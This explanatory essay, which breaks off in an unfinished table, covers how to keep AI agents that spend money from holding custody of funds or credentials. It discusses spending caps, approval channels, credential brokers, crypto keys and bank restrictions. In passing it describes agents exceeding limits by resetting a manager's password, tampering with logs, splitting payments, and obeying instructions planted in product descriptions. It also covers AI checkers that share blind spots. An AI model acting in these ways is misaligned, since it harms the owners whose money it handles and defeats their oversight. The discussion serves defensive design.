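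Most of Knight's controls against mistaken orders acted before an order reached SMARS, but SMARS itself created the faulty orders. No automatic control linked order sending to the $2 million limit. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen showed neither the limits nor any automatic alerts.

The SEC had written its 2010 rule to prevent this kind of accident. Its example was a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The rule was in force when Knight failed, but Knight had reviewed its compliance mainly by listing its existing controls and confirming that each one worked. That kind of review cannot find an order that goes through no control. A company should instead list every way money could leave and look for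 the check on each.

Listing every path by which an agent can reach resources is hard, even for someone who built the whole system. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an operating system that routes agents' requests through a central checkpoint. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the checkpoint covered 100% of 123 paths. Son withdrew the claim after a new count found 59 paths, six of which reached resources without passing the checkpoint.

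Saltzer and Schroeder explained that such gaps last because people doing normal work rarely try improper routes, so nobody notices that one is open. They recommended that systems refuse access by default and permit only what someone has specifically allowed. A mistake then tends to block a legitimate request, and somebody complains. The supply agent would therefore start with network access only to the payment service and a few approved suppliers, with connections added as the work requires them.

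Even a check on every path is weak if it runs inside the agent's own program. Son points out that many safety checks for agents are software libraries in that program, so the agent's code can skip them.

### Who can change the limits?

Saltzer and Schroeder noted that finding out whether a user can read a file means checking the user's current permissions, whether the user can change those permissions, whether the user can change who may change them, and so on. A spending cap on an AI agent needs the same check. If the agent can't edit the cap but can reset the password of a manager who can, it can log in as the manager and change the cap.

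*Agenra* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, sensibly lets an agent request actions but not change the policy, register trusted values or issue approvals. The restriction on trusted values is easy to overlook, but a rule that the agent may buy only from approved suppliers does not limit the agent if it can add suppliers to the list.

The SEC's rule for brokers requires a broker to keep the limits on its orders under its "direct and exclusive control", with narrow exceptions. FINRA has criticised firms that let an exchange or trading platform set these limits without involving the firm. The exchange doesn't bear the broker's losses, even if it has no wish to harm the broker. The developer of an AI agent is in a similar position if it also sets the agent's default spending limits.

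Companies need to change mandates, and they can make safe changes easier than dangerous ones. For example, any manager could lower the agent's cap immediately, but raising it would require two managers and a day's delay. The delay gives the company time to notice an unintended change.

### Approvals and reports need separate channels

A spending limit fails when the agent can reach the channel that approves changes to the limit. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found this in experiments with AI agents. Approval of individual payments has the same weakness.

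*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a two-part test for an approval. Someone who has taken over the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must apply to exactly the action that follows. A manager's "yes" typed in a chat window that the agent controls fails this test. So does a manager's approval of a whole session of work, because the agent can use that approval for other things.

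European payment law already applies the second part of the test to people who pay online. The code a customer enters must be tied to the amount and the payee, the customer must see both, and any change to either cancels the code. Under the same rule, a manager's approval for the supply agent to pay a glove supplier $800 would not authorize a payment of $8,000 or a payment to anyone else. Agent software often falls short of this standard. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems for running agents and concluded that none produced an approval record that an outside party could verify.

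Reports need the same separation. Peregrine's auditors learned that the company's owner had been answering the letters they sent to its bank. The payment service should therefore send its statements to an inbox that the agent cannot open.

### Seeing what an instruction will do

Bybit's staff approved a theft because their screens showed a false description of it. An AI approver can make the same mistake. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 current language models to approve or refuse agents' requests. The models caught 30% of the bad requests when they saw the agent's own description. When they saw a summary that separate software had generated from the actual request, they caught 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled bad ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials.

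Accurate information about a single instruction is sometimes not enough to judge whether to allow it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals of some invoices. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report". The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the agent has put the full invoice records in the file.

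They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, each of whom made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
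| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference between the last two screens ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions.

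A payment service needs to keep a running total of what the agent spends. If it only compares each order with a $500 limit, the agent can place any number of $500 orders. The service also needs to recognise when two supplier names lead to the same bank account.

### Statements that somebody compares

A payment record shows that money moved, but not that anyone had authorised the payment or that the goods arrived. Gong and colleagues therefore want companies to keep evidence from before and after each payment, and to treat a purchase as complete only after confirming delivery.

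Knight had the information it needed to stop its losses but did not use it. One part of its system had recorded that the market had filled the customers' orders, but that record never reached SMARS. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Even a crude comparison every few seconds would have shown 212 orders going in and far more coming out.

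Knight's computers also sent staff 97 automatic emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. A company that relies on statements has to give a particular person the job of reading them and the authority to stop the agent.

Saltzer and Schroeder compared detecting tampering to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but the damage to the cabinet will show. They warned that computers rarely offer this protection, because a skilled attacker can repair the damage and alter the record of it. An AI agent might alter its own activity log in the same way.

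If the supply agent's account holds $1 million and nobody reconciles the statements, a cap of $5,000 a day only slows the loss, and the whole amount can be gone in 200 days.

### Stopping first and diagnosing later

Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too and increased the number of bad orders. The mistake cost Knight an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

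An agent is easier to stop when it doesn't have custody of money or credentials. The company can tell the payment service to refuse the agent's orders without needing the agent's cooperation or knowing which computer the agent is running on. If the agent held a copy of the card number, the company would have to get the card cancelled and hope the bank acted in time.

Revocation and spending limits must also cover instructions that have been sent but not yet carried out. Knight's position limits for some trading groups ignored orders it had sent that the market had not yet filled. A payment service should count pending payments towards the agent's cap and cancel them when it suspends the agent.

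Stopping an agent abruptly can do harm. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that withdrawing access in the middle of a task may badly disrupt the user, but letting the user finish may be unacceptable. A half-completed glove order is a small nuisance, so the company can suspend the supply agent on slight suspicion. Suspending an agent that runs a hospital's purchasing requires a more careful plan, such as having a staff member ready to take over urgent orders.

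Someone must also be able to suspend the agent within the one day that the loss bound assumes. If only one manager can do this and is away for a three-day weekend, the bound rises from $40,000 to $50,000.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Companies often add a second checker to catch what the first one misses, but it helps less if the two tend to miss the same things. If each misses 5% of bad instructions and their mistakes are independent, 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05) get past both.

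Now suppose that the two share a flaw, such as misreading amounts in foreign currencies, which makes both miss 2% of bad instructions. Each still misses 5% overall, so each misses about 3.06% of the remaining instructions for reasons of its own (0.03 ÷ 0.98). The share that both miss is then:

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.0306²) ≈ 0.0209, or about 2.1%

| Relationship between the checkers | Share that both miss | Missed out of 10,000 bad instructions |
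|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 0.25% | 25 |
| A shared flaw that affects 2% of instructions | About 2.1% | 209 |
| Identical mistakes | 5% | 500 |

A third checker with the same flaw would only reduce the 2.1% to just over 2%, because all three would miss the instructions that the flaw affects.

Measurements of AI models suggest that the shared flaw in this example is modest. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to choose the better of two answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors), compared with about 0.39 in the 2% example. Judging answers is a different task from refusing payments, so the figures may not carry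 over exactly.

Using models from different companies helped little, because among the six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same one. Pairing a leading model with a smaller, openly available one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the smaller models were right only about two thirds of the time.

Earlier work also found that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Models from the same developer agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models. A company therefore can't assume that more accurate models will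 be more independent checkers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

Separation is weakest when the decider and the custodian are copies of one model. If the agent misreads an invoice, a copy reading the same invoice will probably make the same mistake. Wording that an attacker uses to mislead one will probably mislead the other too. The company can make shared mistakes less likely by giving the custodian different evidence, such as the supplier's bank details from the company's own records instead of the email that the agent read. But it would still have little reason to treat the mistakes as independent and multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

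### A program, a person or another model?

A fixed program should hold the money and enforce the mandate. It applies the same rules to every order, and the wording of an email cannot create an exception. Its mistakes come mostly from missing rules and wrong data, so they are less likely to coincide with a language model's misreadings, unless the same model wrote the rules.

*Agenra* explains that the program cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote into it, and that if someone has entered the wrong address in a directory, the program will use that address. It also cannot determine whether the company needs forty boxes of gloves.

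A person can answer that question but may stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. In a test with dangerous commands, testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, while an AI classifier caught 89%, according to the website Hyrax, which summarises Anthropic's figures. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions, so an outside replication would be valuable.

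Other evidence also shows that user review can fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the software approve everything automatically, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do; some reports involved both. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on review because of time pressure, fatigue or overload.

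Better approval screens won't solve this if there are too many requests. In the study of these screens, the median decision took 33 seconds with the most effective design. If twenty agents each send 50 requests a day, a person would need more than nine hours to review them at that speed. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, and half the actions were unsafe, so the study did not test how people behave when only one request in a thousand is unsafe.

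People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users approve nearly all of the agent's individual requests but reject 39% of its plans. A company would use its managers' attention better by having them set the mandate and review a few large or irreversible orders.

A different AI model is most useful as a check between the program and the person. It can read every order without tiring and catch purchases that make no sense, but it may share the agent's blind spots or be misled by the agent's explanation. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes treating that explanation as an untrusted claim and checking it against the application's facts.

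The company should let this model refuse an order or refer it to a person, but never approve one that the program has rejected. The model's mistakes can then delay a legitimate purchase or fail to stop a foolish one, but the $5,000 limit holds even if the agent and the reviewing model make the same mistake.

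## How does separation work when an agent spends money?

The supply-ordering agent never holds the company's money, so each purchase has to pass from the agent's decision to a payment that another program makes. Gong and colleagues call their design for this handover authority–inference separation, "inference" being the model's choice of a payment. It would handle one purchase, forty boxes of gloves at $12 each, in six steps:

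1. The agent fills in a form with fixed fields, including the item, the amount ($480), the supplier and the payment method. It can add its reasons, but they have no influence on the check that follows.
2. A separate program with fixed rules compares the form with the mandate. It checks that the company has registered this agent, that a named employee answers for it, that the mandate is still in force, and that the supplier and amount are within the current limits. If it can't verify one of these, it refuses the order or refers it to a person, and it records why.
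3. If the order passes, the program issues a signed token for a single payment. The token contains an expiry time, a number that works only once, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the exact contents of the form. Changing one digit of the amount would produce a different hash.
4. The payment service verifies the token against the form and pays the supplier. It marks the token as used in the same operation, so that a second request cannot get through in between.
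5. The order stays open until the warehouse confirms that the gloves arrived.
6. Accounts staff compare the authorisation, the payment and the delivery. If they don't match, the record shows how old the discrepancy is, when it must go to someone more senior and who may write it off.

An attacker who copied the token would gain little, because it only works for one $480 payment to this supplier, whereas a copied card number works at any shop that accepts the card until somebody cancels it.

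The purchase cannot go ahead if the control program is offline. Gong and colleagues want companies to write a manual procedure in advance, with its own approvers and records. Otherwise, staff who urgently need to pay someone may bypass the control and keep doing so.

### What the test of this design measured

Gong and colleagues built their 48 test cases from twelve scenarios, each repeated in four areas of finance. Nine scenarios were unauthorised actions, two were legitimate payments, and in one the payment went through but the service never arrived. The table shows the results by type of case for the three designs in the first section.

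| What the case contained | Cases | Allowed with direct access | Allowed by the coordinating software | Allowed by the separate control program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An excessive amount, a forbidden asset, an expired mandate or a missing approval | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| An outdated policy, or a planted instruction to ignore the rules | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| A recipient or payment route that changed after the check | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
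| An authorisation that somebody had already used | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **All unauthorised actions** | **36** | **36** | **20** | **0** |
| Legitimate payments | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The coordinating software caught every payment that already broke a simple rule when it was checked. Twelve of its 20 failures happened after the check. For example, it approved a payment to the right recipient, but the recipient wasn't checked again when the money was sent.

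In the four cases where the service never arrived, both weaker designs recorded the purchase as complete, while the separate control program kept it open for someone to resolve. The control program also filled in all 13 items that Gong and colleagues chose as necessary to reconstruct a decision, compared with 53.8% for the coordinating software and 38.5% for direct access. Several of these items are records that their own design exists to produce, so the comparison favours it.

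These counts are not failure rates, because the test used fixed cases and no live model. A design that must check whether a token is new rejects every used one, however many cases the researchers run. The coordinating software's figure of 20 depends on which checks the researchers gave it. With a reliable record of used authorisations, it would have allowed 16.

The test also left out parallel payments and theft of the control program's signing key. A fake invoice for $480 from an approved supplier would probably pass all three designs. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of payment controls for agents, has a level where the policy lets the agent pay anyone up to $50,000, and counts such transfers as correct behaviour.

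Gong and colleagues also examined real payments to see how much an outsider could verify. They collected 1,700 recent blockchain transactions connected with x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services in stablecoins (crypto tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar). Of these, 1,193 fitted the pattern of an x402 payment. They totalled about $471, with a median of ten cents and a maximum of $25. The sample was not random, so it is weak evidence of the market's size.

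Anyone could read the payer, recipient, amount and expiry of each payment from the blockchain. The records did not show whether an AI agent had made the payment, who had given it authority or whether the seller had delivered anything. Blockchain records can therefore replace the bank statement in the sixth step, but not the mandate or the delivery note.

### Who holds the key to a crypto wallet?

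The question of custody is clearest when agents pay in crypto, because whoever holds the private key controls the money. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects agents to experiment with crypto before conventional finance because a bank has to identify its customer before it opens an account, whereas a program can control a blockchain address without anyone's permission.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, calls the private key a "bearer asset". A company can ask a software provider to cancel an ordinary access key or narrow its powers, but it cannot cancel the private key of a simple crypto account. If a thief copies that key, the company has to move the money to a new address before the thief takes it.

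If the user keeps the key and signs every transaction, the agent has no custody. A compromised agent can still propose a transfer to a thief and describe it as something else. Bybit's staff approved a transfer disguised in this way. The user also has to be available for every purchase, so many developers put the key in the agent's process (the running program and its memory). An attacker who compromises the agent can then take the entire balance, and can also copy the key and use it after the owner has shut the agent down.

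An agent with the power to transfer money can lose it without any attacker. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot mistakenly sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. The bot had the power to transfer that much, so it had custody under the definition in custody law, whether or not its owner thought of it that way. A $100 cap on tips, enforced outside the bot, would have limited the loss to $100.

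Programmable accounts offer such a cap. The Ethereum standard ERC-4337 separates permission to make a transaction from ownership of the main key, so the account can apply its own rules. An owner could give the agent a second key that can pay only three named suppliers, up to a total of $200 a day, through Friday. If an attacker takes over the agent on Wednesday morning, they can spend at most $600 before the key expires, and only with those suppliers. The owner can also cancel the second key without moving the money.

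The rules must cover withdrawal allowances as well as transfers. On Ethereum, an account can give another program a standing allowance to withdraw its tokens. A compromised agent could grant one to an attacker without transferring any money itself, and the attacker could empty the account a week later. Errors in the account's own code could also let the agent, or anyone else, bypass the limits.

When a key is split, several parties each hold a share, and a certain number of them must take part in every signature. Suppose the agent, the company's control program and a backup service hold one share each, and any two can sign. An attacker who compromises the agent gets one share, which cannot move money by itself. The split protects the money only if the control program checks each transaction before signing. If it signs whatever the agent sends, the attacker can spend the full balance without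 obtaining a second share.

The last option is to seal the key in hardware, such as a security module or a protected area of a processor. The chip signs transactions internally and never reveals the key, so an attacker who takes over the agent cannot copy it and can no longer steal once the company disconnects the agent. Until then, the agent can request a transfer of the whole balance, and an ordinary signing chip will sign it. The hardware protects the money only if it, or a system that checks requests before they reach it, also enforces the mandate.

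Split keys and sealed hardware are therefore better at protecting the owner's main key than at restraining an agent that is allowed to request signatures. A company can combine them with a programmable account that holds only a few days' spending. It keeps the main key, which can change the account's rules, in sealed hardware or split into several shares, and gives the agent a limited key.

Cloudflare, which runs network services for about a fifth of websites, has announced a commercial product of this kind. *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, by Papper, describes an account wallet for the human owner and separate "virtual wallets" for agents. The owner sets each agent's allowance, approved merchants and maximum transaction size. An agent that reaches its limit has to ask an authorised person for more. Papper argues that the caps make agents more useful, because an owner who can lose at most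 $10 can let an agent try dozens of paid services without watching it. At the time of the announcement, customers could only reserve a name, and Cloudflare planned to add payments in the following months.

### Card tokens and signed mandates

Most shops don't take stablecoins, so an agent that buys ordinary goods usually needs a card. A card token is a substitute number that the card network or issuer links to the real account. It can be limited to a single merchant, a fixed amount or a certain period. A virtual card does much the same job for business purchases. An attacker who takes over an agent that holds one can spend only what the restrictions still allow, as with a limited key to a programmable account.

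Payment companies now promote these products for agents. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October FIS, a large payments processor, called for virtual cards that each belong to one agent and have a spending limit, a list of approved merchants and automatic expiry. An executive at the payments company WEX made a similar case in PYMNTS's *B2B Payments Already Have the Controls AI Agents Need* (2026). Both companies stand to gain from this, but the technology is well established and businesses could adopt it without waiting for new standards.

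Even with a restricted card, the issuer knows little about what the agent was supposed to buy. It sees the merchant and the total, but it usually can't tell whether $480 at an office supplier went on gloves or gift cards. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes bankers at an industry conference discussing this gap and how they might verify what a shopper had delegated.

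Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses the gap with signed mandates, which are digital documents that carry the user's authorisation. Any later change to a mandate invalidates its signature. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, describes separate mandates for the checkout and the payment, each with an open and a closed form.

A user who won't be present for the purchase signs open mandates first, for instance to allow running shoes for up to $120. When the agent finds a pair, the merchant signs the details of the checkout. The closed mandates include a hash of those details, which ties the payment to that particular pair of shoes at that price. The mandates and receipts then provide evidence if the user and the shop disagree later. (An earlier version of AP2 used three documents, for the user's intent, the contents of the cart and the payment.)

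The signatures protect the documents but not the reasoning that went into them. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which describes attacks on AP2 using planted instructions, points out that the protocol does not establish whether the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. For example, a seller could hide a sentence in a product description telling shopping agents to rank the item first. An agent that obeyed might choose an inferior pair of shoes within the user's limits, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) proposes a defence against this problem.

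The value of an AP2 signature also depends on who can produce it. The protocol accepts either a credential that belongs to the user or a key held by a trusted agent provider. In the second case, the company that supplies the agent may also control the signature that authorises its purchases. It would then need to keep the key away from the agent and apply the user's limits before signing. Otherwise the agent could in effect approve its own purchases, and the signed mandate would not prove that the user had authorised them.

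### What retailers and banks allowed in 2026

In October 2026, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* announced "Agent Profiles", which let customers use outside agents to shop without giving those agents a password or card number. The feature was due within a month. Each agent gets its own profile inside the customer's account. The customer can approve every purchase or let the agent spend up to a limit, and can delete the profile at any time.

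When an agent shops at Walmart with the customer's own login, its purchases are mixed with the customer's, so a household can't tell which orders the software placed (Rijo, 2026, *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*). Profiles replace this arrangement by showing the agent's orders separately in the Walmart account. The customer can read them there without asking the agent, so they serve as an independent record.

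Walmart gave $50, $100 and $200 as example limits but, as Rijo noticed, did not say whether a limit applies to each order, day or month. With a $100 limit, an agent that places 20 orders a day could spend $2,000 a day if the limit applies to each order, $100 a day if it is daily, and about $3 a day on average if it is monthly. Without knowing which period applies, a customer cannot work out the maximum loss.

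Walmart also sells the goods, so it profits when an agent spends more. This is a milder form of the conflict that arises when an adviser's affiliate holds client assets. A bank or card company that set the limit independently would have less reason to make it generous. Walmart still has some reason to be careful, since returns are expensive and customers who feel cheated may leave.

Amazon, by contrast, promotes its own shopping agents and blocks those of other companies, including Meta's Muse, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Blocking prevents a careless outside agent from buying anything on the site, but customers who want to use an agent there have to use the seller's own.

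Large US banks restricted outside agents in the same month. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports three policies:

- Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there. Customers can still give certain data-sharing services read-only access.
- Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for payments they authorise. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account.
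- JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside agents until it has built its own tools to protect customers.

Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks had already detected agents inside customer accounts, some of them attempting transactions that violated the banks' policies. Cross adds that the broker Charles Schwab was blocking a double-digit number of unauthorised agent logins each week. The title of PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) states the banks' common position.

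Read-only access is a strict form of separation. The agent can study the account and recommend a transfer, and the customer decides whether to make it. An agent with the customer's login can usually send money to a stranger. SEC staff check for this same ability when they decide whether an adviser with a client's password has custody.

The banks have a second motive. In a report cited by Albu, the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warns that agents could move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, while the average US checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

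A complete ban on agents moving money protects customers, but it also helps banks keep their deposits. A narrower rule could let an agent move limited sums between accounts that the bank has verified as belonging to the same customer, and require a person to approve payments to anyone else. The agent could then move savings to an account with a better interest rate without being able to give the money away.

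Ant International has introduced a business account that agents can use to move money within permissions the owner sets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). If an agent has a dedicated account rather than permission to use the main one, it can lose only the money the owner put there, even if every control fails, provided that the account has no overdraft or automatic top-up.

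### Why limits on single payments miss harmful sequences

An agent can get around a limit on single payments by splitting its spending, much as criminals split a large cash deposit to stay below a bank's reporting threshold. In an example from *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), three $90 purchases each pass a $100 limit but together exceed a $250 budget.

A running total catches this, but only if it includes payments still in progress. Suppose an agent has $100 of its allowance left and sends five payments of $80 at once. If the service checks all five before any reduces the allowance, they all pass and the agent spends $400. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* notes that Cloudflare had not published how its allowance would handle simultaneous payments.

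Two research designs count spending toward a limit at different points. *APEX* (2026), a system for agents that pay for access to online services, counts only completed payments toward the day's spending. Requests that never lead to a payment don't use up the limit, but payments in progress could exceed it unless the system checks and records each one in a single step. *AESP* (2026) reserves the money when it approves a payment and includes reservations in its daily, weekly and monthly totals. This is safer when agents make payments in parallel, but the system has to release the money if an order isn't completed.

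In its tests, *APEX* cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150, compared with payments without a policy, and 52.8% of requests succeeded. The paper attributes the low success rate to requests that would have exceeded the budget. This shows that the cap stopped some spending, but not whether the blocked purchases would have been wasteful. A lower cap would have cut spending further, even if it blocked useful purchases.

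Other harmful sequences never exceed a total. InfoQ lists rules that companies might want but that an allowance, a merchant list and a maximum payment cannot express:

- The agent may not pay two suppliers for the same thing within an hour.
- It may pay a supplier only after checking it against an approved catalogue.
- It must get approval before its first purchase from a new merchant.

To apply the first of these, the payment service needs a record of earlier payments and what each one was for. It also needs information about what happens outside the payment system. An agent could buy a $90 chair from an approved shop, return it for store credit and spend the credit on something the company never allowed. The payment service would record only an ordinary purchase. The company can prevent this by requiring the shop to send refunds to the original account, much as the cash from a share sale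 goes to the fund's account rather than the manager's.

Overlapping permissions cause a similar problem. In *AESP*, an agent can have several policies, and a payment goes through if any one of them allows it. This is convenient when the agent has a separate limit for each supplier. But if someone forgets to remove a broad emergency policy, payments that exceed the narrower limits can still go through. *AESP* requires a person to authorise any change that widens an agent's permissions, which helps only if that person reviews all the policies together.

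*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) takes a different approach for agents that trade crypto assets. Its control calculates what a group of transactions would do to the wallet before signing, instead of judging the transactions by their descriptions. It adds up the value that would leave the wallet and subtracts the value that would come back and any payments to approved recipients. What remains is the unexplained loss, L, which has to satisfy two conditions:

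L ≤ s × V + f

losses so far in the session + L ≤ session budget

Here V is the value of the assets leaving the wallet, excluding approved payments, s is the share of V that the agent may lose to fees and price movements, and f is a small fixed allowance. Suppose s is 2%, f is $1 and the session budget is $50. An agent that exchanges $1,000 of one coin for $990 of another loses $10, which is below the $21 the first condition allows. It can make five such trades. A sixth would bring the total loss to $60, so the control does not sign it, even though the trade meets the first condition.

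The same control forbids the agent from leaving an untrusted program with a standing allowance or giving away contracts that the wallet owns. The loss estimate depends on prices, which can change before the transaction takes effect, so the control allows for a range around each price. If the true price falls outside that range, the estimate may be wrong.

### Which payments can a company reverse?

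A mistake costs less if the company can get the money back, so the mandate should specify which payment methods the agent may use. The table shows whether a company in the United States can usually recover a payment made by each method.

| Payment method | Can the payer get the money back? |
|---|---|
| Credit card | Often. The payer can dispute a charge that nobody authorised or goods that never arrived, and the card issuer may take the money back from the merchant. |
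| Bank debit, which the recipient collects | Sometimes. A consumer generally has 60 days after the statement to report an unauthorised debit, but a business may have only about two banking days. |
| Wire transfer or instant payment | Rarely. The sender can ask for the money back, but the recipient may refuse or may have moved it. |
| Stablecoin or other crypto transfer | Almost never without the recipient's help. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze coins, but the sender has no general right to demand it. |

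A right to dispute unauthorised payments may not cover a bad purchase that the agent was authorised to make, and who pays for that is a question of liability. Companies also have to check their statements often enough to meet the time limits for disputes. A business that reviews its bank account once a month will almost always miss a two-day deadline.

Crypto payments are final partly because of how services use them. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* proposes an x402 scheme in which agents use a service first and settle later, which leaves time for disputes. In a trial of a related product, web crawlers were charged once at the end of each day instead of for every page. Settling later increases the seller's risk of not being paid, so it suits small sums and customers the seller can identify.

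Companies that buy from each other have an older solution, paying on invoice after the goods arrive. In the glove purchase, this puts the fifth step before the fourth, so the company's payment service can hold the $480 until the warehouse confirms delivery. If the supplier sends only thirty boxes, it gets paid for thirty. New customers may not get these terms, and sellers of digital services usually want payment at once. But when a company has the choice, paying after delivery protects it better than the right to a refund.

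A company can set a lower limit for payments that it can't reverse. For example, it might let the supply agent spend $500 at a time by card but only $50 in stablecoins. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) extends this idea to a whole group of agents and to effects other than payments. Its control keeps a shared total of irreversible harm and blocks any otherwise permitted action that would take the total over the limit.

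Payments are the easy part of that calculation because each one has an amount. To include a deleted file or an email to the wrong customer in the same budget, somebody has to assign it a dollar value, and a bad estimate makes the limit either useless or obstructive.

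## Can credentials be held in custody?

A company can hold a credential in custody by giving it to a broker, a separate program that keeps the password or key and uses it to perform operations when an agent sends a request. The agent receives the result but not the credential. The payment service in the supply example is a broker that only makes payments. A broker can also read a database, publish software or change a website, but those operations usually have no price, so a spending cap does not limit them. The company has to specify which operations the broker may perform.

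### One request through a broker

Suppose the supply agent wants to know whether the gloves have shipped, and the supplier's ordering system only answers requests that carry the company's key. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a broker that would handle this in six steps:

1. The agent's program opens a session with the broker. The broker asks the operating system which program is calling, so another program can't simply claim to be the agent.
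2. The agent asks for permission to read orders at the supplier's address. It refers to the key by a label, such as SUPPLIER_KEY.
3. The broker compares the request with the company's policy, then grants it, refuses it or asks a person.
4. If the broker grants the request, it issues a handle, a reference that works only in this session, for a limited time and a limited number of uses. The agent sends the handle back with the order number. It adds a sequence number, a random value and the time, so that nobody can record the message and send it again.
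5. The broker checks the handle, the supplier's address and the form of the request. Only then does it add the key and contact the supplier. It removes any credentials from the reply before passing it to the agent.
6. The broker records the operation in a log that reveals later tampering.

An attacker who takes over the agent can ask about orders while the session lasts, but cannot take the key and use it elsewhere. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar broker for healthcare agents, which also limits the number and size of each agent's requests. Both designs depend on keeping the agent and the broker apart. Jin and colleagues assume the attacker does not control the computer's operating system, since someone who did could read the key from the broker's memory.

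In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 probes on a broker that their own company sells. A program in the agent's workspace made an authenticated request to the code-hosting site GitHub, but it could not find the key in its settings, its files or the request it had prepared. The broker did not attach the key to requests to five other sites. All 16 probes had the expected security result, although one connection failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. The test was small and did not cover redirects, which might send a request carrying the key to another site.

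Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding the broker, on a scale where 25 is worst. The threat from users pasting keys into prompts fell from 25 to 4. The threat from keys with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because storing a key elsewhere doesn't narrow what it can do. The scores are expert judgments rather than measurements, but they fit the earlier point that custody also needs a mandate.

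### Three ways to give an agent access

Many agents still use long-lived keys. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Of these servers, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working.

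A short-lived token is a compromise between handing over such a key and using a broker. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from Cloudflare, describes tokens that an identity service issues for a single task, such as reading three database tables for the next ten minutes. Each token works only with a second key, which the agent's scaffolding holds and the model never receives, so someone who copies the token alone can't use it.

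| | Long-lived key | Short-lived, narrow token | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
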